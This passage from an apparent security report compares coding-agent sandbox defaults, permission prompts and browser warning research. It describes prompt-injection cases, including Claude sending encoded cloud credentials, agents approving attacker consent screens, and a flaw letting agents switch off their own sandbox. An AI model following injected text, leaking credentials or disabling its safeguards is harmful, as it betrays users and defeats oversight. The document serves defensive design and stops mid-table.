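Most coding sandboxes let an agent write only to the project folder and a few others. This stops the agent from adding commands to the startup file in the developer's home folder, but Pillar's findings show that a project folder can contain files that work the same way. An agent that can write a file can therefore also influence what other programs do with it. Someone setting a sandbox's defaults has to know which programs read files in each writable folder and what access those programs have.

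One of those programs may be the agent itself. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can end up in an agent's memory, its instruction files or a project folder. The agent then rereads it at the start of each session, so an attack that worked once can continue after the original web page or bug report is gone.

No default can remove this risk completely, because even ordinary source code is a file that somebody will run. A developer usually tests a finished program on their own computer, outside the sandbox, and any harmful code the agent put in it will run there. But the developer chooses to run the program and has a chance to review it beforehand. A harmful command in a hook, a task file or a Git setting may run as soon as the editor opens the folder, so the defaults should address this automatic execution first.

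### Protecting settings files

Pillar recommends that tools require approval before an agent creates or changes anything that starts programs on the host. For hooks, editor tasks and Git's settings, this would interrupt little work, because developers ask agents to set up a task or hook far less often than they ask for changes to code. When they do, it's reasonable to show them the command that will run.

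The rule works badly for Python environments. An agent changes the project's environment whenever it installs a package, so asking each time would interrupt a large share of ordinary tasks. A list of protected files will also be incomplete, as the misnamed Git folder showed.

Pillar's other suggestion is better here, which is to run the helper programs that act on a project's files under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. If Cursor's Python extension ran the project's copy of Python inside the sandbox, a copy that the agent had altered would have no more access than the agent already has. Finding out which version of Python a project uses doesn't require access to the internet or the user's keys. Some helpers, such as a task that publishes a website, do need more access, and the tool would have to get the user's permission to run them.

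The maker of an editor can restrict only the editor's own helpers. If the developer opens the same folder in another editor or a terminal, those restrictions don't apply to the programs there. Giving the agent a separate copy of the project avoids this problem, since nothing outside the sandbox opens the copy until the developer has reviewed the changes. But the developer can then no longer watch edits appear in the editor, which is much of the appeal of a product like Cursor. A separate copy is therefore a good default for agents that work unattended, but is harder to justify for agents that work alongside the developer.

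### Closing local services

Blocking all local services would disrupt a lot of programming. Tests often need a database on the same machine, web developers preview their work through a local server, and many projects start their tools through Docker.

A sandbox could instead block local services by default and let the user allow them individually. Chrome's permission covers every service on the user's machine, which is too broad for an agent. A database of test data is usually safe to allow, but access to Docker can give an agent control of the whole computer. A developer who needs the database has no reason to allow Docker too.

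AI-Jail, a sandbox for coding agents, changed its default in July 2026 so that users have to request access to Docker and see a warning when they do. This doesn't inconvenience people who don't use Docker. Those who do are no safer once they grant access, because the agent can do as much through Docker as before. They would be better off running a second copy of Docker inside a virtual machine that has access only to the project. This would use more memory and disk space, but the agent could still build and run containers.

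### Marking files that an agent wrote

Pillar also proposes that tools record whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent. An editor could then refuse to run a task an agent wrote until someone approved it. This would interrupt less work than a ban, because the agent could write any file and approval would be needed only when a program outside the sandbox was about to run one.

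A record of which files an agent wrote becomes less useful as agents write more of the code. If an agent has edited nearly every file in a project, a warning that it wrote this one gives the developer no reason to look closely. The record is also easy to lose, since Git does not keep it when a developer shares the project. And it would not have helped with the attack on Claude Code's settings, because the file came from a stranger's repository and no agent had touched it.

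For files that start programs, it makes more sense to record what the user has approved. When the user accepts a hook or task, the tool would store a fingerprint of it and of any script it runs. The tool would ask again if any of these changed, whether an agent, a colleague or an attacker made the change. Most projects rarely change these files, so the tool would seldom need to ask. The record has to stay outside the folders that the agent can write to, or the agent could approve its own changes.

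## Permission prompts in browsers and in coding agents

Many of the defaults described so far leave the final decision to the user. SOPGuard asks before private text crosses between sites, and Claude Code now asks before it reads a strange project's settings. These prompts protect users only if they read them and can tell a good request from a bad one. Browser makers have measured how people respond to millions of warnings and requests, and people responded better than many security engineers expected.

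### Certificate warnings

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks the certificate that proves the site's identity. A faulty certificate can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, or just that the site's operator made a mistake. The browser usually can't distinguish the two cases, so it shows a warning and lets the user continue.

Early studies suggested that these warnings were nearly useless. In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), 100 people encountered certificate warnings while looking up information in a laboratory. On their banks' websites, 90% clicked through the warning in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. Only 55% did so in Firefox 3, which had replaced a small dialog box with a full-page warning. These figures come from the survey of earlier research in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013). The paper also reports that when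 Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt therefore measured ordinary browsing. In May and June 2013, they collected data on 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome from users who had agreed to share it. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

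| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The site's certificate is faulty | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six warnings most of the time. Chrome and Firefox showed certificate warnings for the same kind of fault, but Chrome's users were about twice as likely to click through. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and called the connection untrusted.

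Design does not explain the whole gap. Chrome did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, including Google and PayPal, so its figure left out cases where people may be most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, so it did not repeat the warning on later visits. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox but 90% in Chrome.

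A well-designed warning can protect many people. In Chrome 37, Google changed the browser's warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, though more than a third still went ahead.

Requiring more clicks did not seem to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users bypassed the warning more often. Firefox required three clicks to get past a warning about a faulty certificate, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click whatever is necessary, which is a reason to doubt that adding an "Are you sure?" after an agent's approval prompt would help much.

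The same data contain signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common certificate warnings were about untrusted issuers. Users clicked through 82% of these warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and took longer. This is consistent with repetition reducing attention, but the study compared different kinds of warning and did not vary how many each person saw.

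Technical skill did not make people more cautious, either. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against a fake website. Using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise, and the pattern did not hold for every type of warning. But the result is a reason not to assume that developers will examine an agent's requests more carefully than other people would.

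### Quieter requests for notifications

Certificate warnings are fairly rare. Requests to send notifications, the messages a website can display when it isn't open, made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome in March 2020. For *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues studied more than 800 million of these prompts over ten days that month. Users granted 10% of them on desktop and 21% on Android phones.

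Google responded by making some requests easier to ignore. Chrome showed a crossed-out bell in the address bar instead of opening a box, and users who wanted notifications could click the bell. It did this on the sites whose requests people granted least often, and for users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. In a trial with more than 40 million users, refusals fell by 22.5% on desktop and 30% on Android, while grants fell by no more than 5%.

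These rules reached too few prompts. The list of sites covered only 1–3% of notification requests, and only 14% of users had refused often enough for the second rule to apply. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes the second rule's replacement, a small model on the user's device that predicts whether the user will grant a request. Its inputs include how the user answered earlier prompts and whether the user had just clicked or typed something. Chrome uses the model only if the user has seen at least four full prompts in the past 28 days.

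On desktop computers, Chrome used the model for 43% of notification requests and quieted 96% of those. Harbach and colleagues estimated its precision at above 99%, which may be too high because people can't grant a request they haven't noticed. About half of the 13,100 people they surveyed had not noticed the quiet version. 84% of respondents found quieting at least moderately helpful, and only 10% felt very uneasy about it.

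Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* (2025) reported that Chrome would start withdrawing notification permission from sites a user rarely interacts with. The original prompt on Android blocked the page until the user answered. Chrome 155 will have a smaller request that lets people keep browsing, according to Android Authority.

People may still be answering these prompts thoughtfully. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) surveyed 25,706 Chrome users about a decision they had made, and most gave a rational reason. People may give better reasons afterwards than they had at the time, but a thoughtful person might also refuse nine in ten notification requests.

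Quiet prompts work because users can safely ignore them. The site doesn't get its permission, and the user keeps reading. An agent's request is harder to ignore because the work may depend on it. A coding tool could still queue a refused action while the agent does something else, so that nobody has to answer in a hurry. It could also withdraw permissions that have gone unused for a month.

Quiet approval would be much riskier. If Chrome wrongly predicts that a user will refuse a request, the user misses a notification, but if a coding tool wrongly predicts that a user will approve one, it might give away an access token.

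### Approval prompts in Claude Code

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files but needed the user's permission to write a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these permission requests. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so a user who read every one closely might also approve nearly all of them. The rate does show that most of the prompts didn't change what the agent did. To measure attention, a vendor could occasionally insert a harmless test request that any careful user ought to refuse, and count how many people approve it.

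Anthropic then added an optional sandbox, which lets commands run without a prompt if they stay within its limits. Prompts fell by 84%. At that rate, a user who used to get 50 prompts a day would get about 8.

- Before the sandbox, the user approves 46.5 requests a day and refuses 3.5.
- With the sandbox, 42 of the prompts disappear and 8 remain.
- If the user still approves 93% of what remains, that comes to 7.4 approvals and 0.6 refusals a day, or about one refusal every two days.

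In that case, about three requests a day that the user would once have refused now run without a prompt. This is fine if the user objected to something the sandbox blocks, such as a connection to an unknown server, but not if the request is to delete half the project, because the project folder is inside the sandbox.

The user might instead refuse more of the remaining prompts, because the sandbox has removed the dull ones. If all 3.5 objectionable requests still led to a prompt, the user would refuse 44% of the remaining 8 prompts. Anthropic's two averages are compatible with either outcome. They also don't show whether the user reads the remaining prompts more carefully or approves them as reflexively as before, so while the sandbox is certainly more convenient, any gain in attention is a reasonable guess.

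According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. For a long bug fix, watching for the agent to go off track probably works better than approving each step. An interruption can save an afternoon's work, but it may come too late to stop a command that leaks a key. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to weaken as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

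Its other remedy is auto mode, which approves safer actions without asking the user. Auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go further than the user wanted, before the agent carries them out. If an agent attempted five such actions and auto mode caught each one independently at that rate, it would catch all five only 39% of the time (0.83⁵). The figure also concerns overeager agents, so it doesn't measure how well auto mode handles an attacker who words a request to get past it.

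Auto mode may still be better than a tired person. That depends on how many of the same actions the person would have refused, which the 93% figure doesn't measure. For someone who would otherwise approve everything, auto mode is clearly an improvement, as long as a sandbox limits what the actions it misses can do.

### When the user pastes in the attack

A permission prompt is a poor defence when an attacker has already deceived the person who will answer it. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, an email that looked like an everyday request for help deceived an employee. It contained a prompt that told Claude to encode cloud credentials and send them out, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

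Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, so it concludes that only limits on file access and egress would have stopped the leak.

Anthropic's conclusion seems right for credentials, since there is almost never a good reason to send them off the machine. A well-written prompt, such as "Send your cloud credentials to an unfamiliar server?", might well have stopped the employee. But the employee had a colleague's email as a reason to say yes, and encoding makes it harder for anyone to see what a command is sending. Unlike a prompt in this case, a blocked connection doesn't depend on a person noticing something the attacker has worked to hide.

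When staff later discussed the working prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Agents that answer the prompt themselves

Websites also have approval prompts. When an outside app requests access to an account, the website shows the account's owner a consent screen with the app's name and a button to approve access. Attackers have long tried to trick people into pressing that button. In the October 2026 study described earlier, Hossen showed that an agent in a logged-in browser will press it for the attacker.

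The attack was only a two-sentence note on a page that the user had asked the agent to summarise. According to the note, the work could not proceed until someone cleared an access review, and the default positive option was recommended. The note contained no instruction to disregard the task, yet the agents approved the access in all 53 runs that had no defence.

The wording of the consent screen made no difference. The access code on the screen contained the word "privileged" in all 53 approvals, and in ten of them the screen also included a request to review the details first. Better wording and layout helped people with certificate warnings, but they don't help when the reader is an agent that treats the button as the next step in its task.

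Written instructions to the agent were unreliable too. The instruction that let through 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 let through only 1 of 10 when the pages marked the attacker's note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. A vendor that tested the instruction only on this second version of the pages would have greatly overestimated its strength.

In another test, the user authorised access to one account and the page asked for access to a different one with a similar name. Haiku tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and sent nothing in eight runs. A stronger model may therefore read consent screens better, but a service cannot tell which model is reading them.

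When Hossen had the service check requests against the user's task, the agents still sent 103 unauthorised requests in 70 runs, but the service rejected them all. However, in 49 of the 53 blocked runs of the consent scenario, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step. A user who trusts that report might approve the access and let the attack succeed, so the service should tell the user directly what it refused and why.

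The test server never required anyone to log in again, although real services can do so before they grant sensitive access. Requiring a fingerprint, or a password that the agent doesn't hold, would at least bring the person back to the screen, though they would still need to read it.

### A sandbox the agent could switch off

An approval system can also fail when the agent can change the rule about when to ask. DeepSeek Harness is an open-source tool from the Chinese company DeepSeek that runs coding agents on a developer's machine. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes how, on a default installation, an agent inside the tool's sandbox could turn it off without the user seeing a prompt.

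The tool had a control interface on the same machine, and commands in the sandbox could reach it without a password or key. An agent that had read an attacker's text could use the interface to switch its own session to a mode with no sandbox and no approval prompts. The tool showed an approval prompt only when a command requested more access than the session already had. This request changed the session's setting instead, so it did not trigger a prompt.

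The security firm OX Research, which reported the flaw, ran the same command in two sessions that started with the same settings. Only the session that had changed its mode could write outside the project folder. VulnCheck, which catalogues software flaws, rated this one 9.4 out of 10. DeepSeek fixed it on 27 August, and VulnCheck published the record on 8 September.

The sandbox had restricted only writing. Reading and network access were open by default, so an agent could already have stolen a key without touching the control interface. Switching the sandbox off mattered because it let the agent change files that run later.

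Like the Docker access that Pillar Security found, this flaw arose because a program on the machine trusted anyone who could contact it. The sandbox should block connections to its own controls, and the controls should require a secret that never enters the sandbox. Either protection would have stopped this attack, and with both, a single mistake would not let it through. The browser in Cursor failed more simply, when the agent reran a blocked command with the sandbox off.

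### When to ask, and who may grant an exception

A prompt is a sound default when it is rare, when it is specific, and when the person who sees it can answer it.

Chrome starts looking for prompts to quiet once a user has seen four in 28 days. The hypothetical Claude Code user, who sees eight prompts a day even with the sandbox on, would reach four in about half a day. Chrome's threshold isn't a measured limit on human attention, and developers may tolerate more prompts from a tool that is doing their work. But the difference is large enough to suggest that vendors should remove many more prompts, by making ordinary work safe inside the sandbox and automatically blocking actions that almost nobody needs.

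A specific prompt names the action, the data and the recipient in its main text, because people rarely look further. In one study, users opened the explanation in Chrome's certificate warning 1.6% of the time, and nobody opened the technical details in Firefox's. The program that enforces the sandbox should write the prompt from the actual request, because an agent's summary may repeat an attacker's description of it. Hossen cites research on coding agents in which a person approved a summary that differed from what then ran.

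Some users can answer permission prompts that others can't. An office worker can decide whether a report should go to the accountant, but not whether a long shell command is safe. Anthropic designed Cowork's original boundary with this in mind and gave users no exceptions to approve. Developers can read shell commands, so it makes sense to ask them more, but the Linux users who ignored phishing warnings are a reason not to rely on their answers.

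An agent should never be able to grant itself an exception, and neither should anything it can write to or control, including project files, web pages, helper agents and local services. Otherwise an attacker who has misled the agent can also approve the exception. This rule has almost no downside, because an agent that needs more access can still ask for it.

For a few actions, a user in the middle of a task shouldn't be able to grant permission. Browsers already have such limits. In 2013, users couldn't click through about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, partly because some website owners had required browsers in advance to accept only a proper encrypted connection. Those owners made the decision once, without time pressure, instead of leaving it to each hurried visitor. An employer could likewise decide in advance that users can't approve the release of company credentials or customer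 records from the sandbox.

A developer will occasionally have a good reason to send a key somewhere that these rules refuse. The exception should then go through a settings page or an administrator, outside the agent's session. That takes longer, but it separates the decision from whatever the agent has just read. The exception should also expire, because, as Anthropic points out, a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after someone approves it. A permission that was sensible in March may cover something different by June.

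## Default permissions compared across vendors

Once a sandbox is running on a user's computer, vendors' defaults usually let the agent's commands write only to the project and a few temporary folders. The defaults differ in whether the sandbox is switched on, which servers commands may contact, and what happens if the sandbox can't start.

The table lists the defaults in each vendor's documentation and the month of the version used. Some defaults may have changed since. Cursor, for example, adopted a new default mode in May 2026 and added a setting for reading files in October.

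| Product | Documentation | On by default | Network access for the agent's commands | Files the commands can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | June 2026 | Yes | None after setup | A container with the project |
| Codex on the user's computer | July 2026 | Yes | None | Write to the project and temporary folders, read more widely |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | October 2026 | No | Once on, no host without approval | Write to the project and a temporary folder, read nearly everything |
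| Claude Code on the web | November 2026 | Yes | A preset list of hosts | A virtual machine with a copy of the project |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | April 2026 | Yes | A preset list of hosts | A temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs |
| Cursor | November 2026 | Yes, for commands that can run in it | A preset list of hosts | Write to the project and temporary folders, read nearly everything |
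| Gemini CLI on macOS | Undated | No | Once on, any host | Write to the project, read widely |
| Docker Sandboxes | November 2026 | Yes | The user picks a preset on first use | A virtual machine, plus the user's own working folder |

### Online for setup, offline for the agent

Codex cloud runs on OpenAI's servers in two phases. Setup scripts first install the project's packages with full internet access. OpenAI then turns off internet access, and the agent starts work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts can also use stored secrets, for example to download a company's private packages, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts.

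This order protects against prompt injection because no model is involved during setup, so an injected instruction has no model to mislead. When the agent later reads a stranger's bug report, it has no stored secret to leak and no connection to leak it through. Of the defaults in the table, this comes closest to the rule David C relayed, that a model's privileges should drop while it processes a stranger's text. Codex cloud drops them for all of the agent's work, which is cruder but doesn't require anyone to determine where each piece of text came from.

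The design does not protect against a malicious package, because packages can run their own code during installation, when both the network and the secrets are available. Teams should therefore give the setup phase only the credentials it needs.

An agent that needs another package partway through a task can't download it. Users can open the network for a particular environment. OpenAI lets them start with an empty allowlist, use a preset called "Common dependencies" with 71 domains, or allow the whole internet. A separate option limits request methods, so users who choose only the preset also allow uploads.

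### Hosted agents that start with an allowlist

GitHub and Anthropic let their hosted agents download packages throughout a task. GitHub switches on a firewall and a recommended allowlist for Copilot's cloud agent. The allowlist covers package registries for twelve programming languages, container registries, operating-system packages, certificate authorities and the downloads for a test browser.

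When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request where the team reviews the agent's changes. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that made the request. This is a good default because reviewers learn of an attempted leak while looking at the code that may have caused it.

The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover MCP servers or the team's setup steps. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. A repository's administrators can allow more hosts or turn the firewall off, unless their organisation has fixed those settings.

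According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, Claude Code on the web runs each session in a new virtual machine. Network access is "Limited" by default, and a preselected option for package managers allows connections to more than a hundred hosts. The same limit applies when packages are installed during setup, whereas OpenAI opens the whole internet at that stage. However, Claude Code's agent keeps its network access while it reads text written by strangers.

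The proxy that holds the user's GitHub token allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. In its 2025 launch post, Anthropic also said the proxy limited the agent's changes to one branch. According to the current documentation, the proxy blocks the agent from deleting branches but does not limit which ones it can update. Teams that relied on the earlier description would need to set that limit on GitHub itself.

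Users can store other keys as "network secrets", which Anthropic's proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine, so the agent can use a key without being able to read it. But any command in the session can read ordinary environment variables. Storing a network secret for a host also generally lets sessions reach that host, even if the allowlist would have blocked it.

Connectors, which link Claude to outside services, also bypass the allowlist because their traffic passes through Anthropic's servers. Even with network access set to "None", the agent can still reach outside services through connectors unless the user turns those off too.

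### What the preset lists allow

Codex cloud's optional list and Cursor's 98-entry default list overlap heavily. Both include GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, and the main Python and JavaScript package registries.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that an injected instruction could make an agent publish private data on GitHub or npm, the JavaScript package registry. It also advises against wildcards that cover cloud storage, since an attacker can rent storage under the same domain. Yet the default allowlist for Claude Code on the web includes every host under amazonaws.com, and Cursor's includes every host under googleapis.com and cloudflarestorage.com. Anthropic's GitHub proxy limits what an agent can do on GitHub but doesn't cover these storage services.

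The Cowork leak needed only one such host. These lists are long because each has to suit every customer, but most projects use only a few programming languages. A tool could read a project's package files and suggest the two or three registries the project needs.

Products also interpret allowlist entries differently. In Copilot's custom allowlist, an entry for `example.com` also covers all its subdomains. In Cursor and in Codex on the user's computer, the same entry covers only that host. The wildcard `*.example.com` includes `example.com` itself in Cursor but not in Codex. A company that copies one list into several products may therefore allow more hosts in some of them than it intended.

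### Sandboxes on the user's own computer

Codex, Claude Code and Cursor apply their sandboxes' limits mainly to shell commands, so some of the agent's other tools fall outside them.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the command sandbox | Connectors, MCP servers, browser tools | File and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks | MCP tools and web fetches |
| Credential files | Readable unless the user blocks them | Readable unless the user blocks them | The SSH key folder is always readable at the default setting |
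| If the sandbox can't start | Refuses the command on macOS | Runs commands without the sandbox | Asks before running commands on Linux |

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on with a command or a setting. On Windows it works only through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. The list of allowed hosts starts empty, and Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new host. The user can allow the host for the session or permanently. A user who chooses "don't ask again" a few dozen times has built an allowlist, probably without reviewing it as a whole.

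Claude Code's auto mode handles this better. Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and a separate model reviews them together with the command. The permission ends when the command does, so a host needed for one installation doesn't stay open for the rest of the project.

If a user blocks reading of a file in Claude Code's sandbox settings, commands can't open it, but Claude's built-in reading tool still can. Guidance from the University of Vermont, updated in August 2026, recommends a managed permission rule for files that Claude should never touch. Users can add exceptions to the sandbox's reading limits but not to such a rule. Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work, and suggests running the whole Claude Code program in a container or virtual machine.

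Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, the recommended default since 29 May 2026. Calls that the user has already approved run immediately, and other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible. A small model reviews the rest, such as a command that needs to write outside the project. The agent can't overrule the model if it blocks a call, but if the agent still considers the call sensible, Cursor asks the user.

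Cursor's default setting lets the agent read files anywhere on the computer that the user can. Since 1 October, users have been able to choose a stricter setting that asks before the agent reads outside the project. In the SSH folder, sandboxed commands under that setting can open only the list of known servers, not the keys, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. The stricter setting would be a better default for most projects, because building and testing code rarely requires reading SSH keys directly.

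Several other local agents start with less protection. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a sandbox that the user has to enable. Its default macOS profile blocks writes outside the project but allows broad reading and network access, which is enough to leak a key. Sandboxing is also optional in Devin's command-line tool and off by default in OpenClaw. According to Google's Antigravity documentation, as quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, that agent's sandbox was off by default and available only on macOS, though this might change.

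### Project files that remain writable

Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all protect some files inside the project because programs outside the sandbox may run them later. Codex makes Git's whole folder read-only, along with folders for its own settings, so an agent needs an exception even to commit its changes. Claude Code protects only Git's settings and hooks, so an agent can still commit.

The vendors also differ in how they protect the instructions that an agent will read in later sessions. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing the project's skills, custom commands and definitions of helper agents. Cursor protects its main settings but leaves its folders for rules, skills and helper agents writable, so an injected instruction could persist there. Blocking writes to those folders would inconvenience developers who ask the agent to create such files, so an approval prompt seems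 a fair compromise.

A project can also bring its own sandbox settings. Cursor adds the hosts that a project allows to the user's list and replaces the user's setting for reading files with the project's. Hosts that the user has blocked stay blocked, and a company's policy can override both the user's and the project's settings. Claude Code is more cautious in at least one respect, since it ignores any project setting that would switch off file isolation. That rule is better because developers shouldn't have to trust a stranger's safety settings in order to use the stranger's project.

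### When the sandbox is missing or gets in the way

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, which may happen because the operating system lacks a feature or the user hasn't installed a required program. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described a warning that appears when this happens. Companies can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead.

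Codex fails more safely. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that on Linux, Codex warns at startup if the sandboxing program bubblewrap is missing, and tries its own copy. On Windows, Codex has a fallback with weaker network isolation, but it refuses any policy that the fallback can't enforce. Cursor asks for approval before running commands if the Linux kernel doesn't support its sandbox.

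The difference between Claude Code and Cursor is smaller than it looks, because Claude Code automatically approves only commands inside the sandbox. A user in Claude Code's ordinary mode should still see prompts for most commands that could change something. The danger is greatest for people who have turned prompts off because they believe the sandbox is running, and for them the right default is to refuse to run without it.

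Sandboxes also block legitimate commands, so both Claude Code and Cursor let the agent retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In Cursor, the reviewing model checks each retry. In Claude Code, the user is prompted to decide in the ordinary mode, a reviewing model decides in auto mode, and the retry runs without review in the mode that skips permissions.

In Claude Code, a standing rule that allows a command also approves running it outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user who allowed a download tool, assuming the sandbox would restrict it, may not expect this. A setting called strict sandbox mode turns off retries outside the sandbox, but commands that the user has explicitly excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

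### Docker's closed network and open folder

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents from several vendors, each in a virtual machine on the developer's computer. Docker's *Local policy* lists three network presets for the user to choose from on first use. "Open" allows all ordinary outbound connections. "Balanced" allows a list of common services, including AI providers, package managers and code hosts. "Locked Down" starts with no allowed hosts, but an agent's set-up package can add those it needs. Under "Balanced" and "Locked Down", Docker blocks unlisted destinations and asks the user about them.

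Asking users to choose at the start avoids imposing a setting that doesn't suit them, but that is when most people know least about what the agent will need. Balanced is the sensible choice for most users, and Docker recommends the Balanced list as a starting point.

Docker keeps credentials on the host, where a proxy adds them to requests. The agent has administrator privileges inside the virtual machine. It also has its own copy of Docker, which prevents the escape through Docker that Pillar Security found in other products. Because this isolation is strong, Docker runs Cursor without approval prompts by default.

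Docker's weak point is the working folder, which its usual command attaches directly when a developer starts an agent. The agent can change anything in that folder, including Git hooks and build scripts that may later run outside the virtual machine. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all protect Git hooks, so Docker's default is weaker in this respect, although its boundary is much stronger.

Docker offers a safer alternative called clone mode. The virtual machine has read-only access to the repository and the agent works on a private copy, so the agent's changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them.

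Docker now lets users make narrow exceptions to its network rules. In May 2026, it blocked private addresses and every protocol except ordinary web traffic, and users could not override this. By November, they could allow other TCP connections, such as SSH, and turn on experimental support for UDP, a protocol common in calls and games. These connections are still blocked by default.

### What explains the differences?

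Default permissions depend largely on where the agent runs. All the hosted agents in the table are isolated by default, but only some of the local agents are. A hosted service has to keep customers apart anyway, and each session starts on a fresh machine, so isolation doesn't disrupt an existing setup. A local sandbox can disrupt tools that already work on the user's computer. In *Agents not able to connect to the internet anymore*, a Cursor user reports that database tests stopped working after an update moved the agent into a sandbox without internet access, so the user switched the sandbox off.

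Hosting doesn't explain the difference in network defaults, though. Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web do the same kind of work on similar machines, but Codex cloud starts offline, while Claude Code on the web starts with access to more than a hundred permitted hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have weighed the same trade-off differently.

The intended user doesn't fully explain why defaults differ between vendors. Anthropic defends a lighter boundary for developers than for office workers, but Codex and Cursor are also for developers, and their sandboxes are on by default.

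Defaults also depend on whether the product is an agent or a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the library behind Claude Code's sandbox, blocks the network and limits writing to a few folders of its own when someone runs it separately without any settings. Inside Claude Code, the same code stays off until the user enables it. Someone who installs a sandbox has asked for restrictions, but users expect a coding agent to work immediately.

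That reasoning makes Claude Code's default understandable, but Codex and Cursor show that a stricter one is practical.

The products are most alike in that their sandboxes restrict commands but leave out some of the agent's other tools. When Anthropic's Cowork runs locally, for example, commands run in an isolated shell, but the desktop app makes web fetches and some MCP connections outside it. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, is a partial exception because its sandbox restricts commands and also limits which hosts its web-fetching tool can contact. An administrator comparing products should therefore check each tool's own limits, since a connector may be able to send data even when commands have no network access.

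### Where settings and behaviour differ

One Cursor user chose the mode that includes the default allowlist and expected commands contacting those hosts to run without prompts, but still got prompts. In *Auto-Run network access sandbox.json + Defaults seems to not be working*, Cursor reproduced the problem and explained that the list only filters connections while a command is running. Before the command runs, the model requests general network permission without access to the list, so Cursor prompts the user.

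*Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* describes a similar experience with Antigravity. The user had allowed the agent to use files that Git ignores, which often include a project's installed packages, but the sandbox still blocked them. One workaround was to disable the list of ignored files between commits. That list often keeps passwords out of a project's shared history, so a fault that made the sandbox too strict led the user to a workaround that could expose them.

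These are individual reports about particular versions, and both describe a product that restricted too much, a fault that users are likely to notice.

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* is ambiguous about whether agents start with network access. It lists "Network isolation" as a control that is "Disabled by default". Read literally, this means that the agent starts with an open network. But the next sentence explains how to declare an allowlist so that the agent can reach the internet, which suggests that network access is off by default. An administrator can check by testing a connection from a new sandbox.

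## What strict defaults cost, and how browsers tightened theirs

Vendors often leave a sandbox off, or allow network access to a hundred hosts, because stricter settings can stop an agent from finishing its work. The looser default is hard to justify if this rarely happens, but if strict settings ruin one task in five, many users will switch the sandbox off. Researchers have now measured how much strict settings interfere with the work of a range of agents, and browser makers have long experience of imposing stricter rules on people who did not ask for them.

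### Twelve agents under three policies

For *Permission Denied*, researchers at Accomplish AI, the company that found the Cowork escape on the Mac, tested 12 coding agents. Each was a model paired with the program that runs it, such as GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex. The agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software or setting up a web server. They tried each task three times under each of three policies:

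- **Open:** the agent had administrator rights, an unrestricted network and permission to write anywhere.
- **No administrator rights:** the agent ran as an ordinary user, with the network still open.
- **Strict:** the agent could also contact only the 205 domains on the allowlist described earlier, and write only to its workspace and some temporary and settings folders.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and a blocked action produced only an ordinary error. Under the strict policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The table shows the agents with the smallest and largest drops in completed tasks, and Luna, whose costs rose least.

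| Agent | Open | No administrator rights | Strict | Rise in cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
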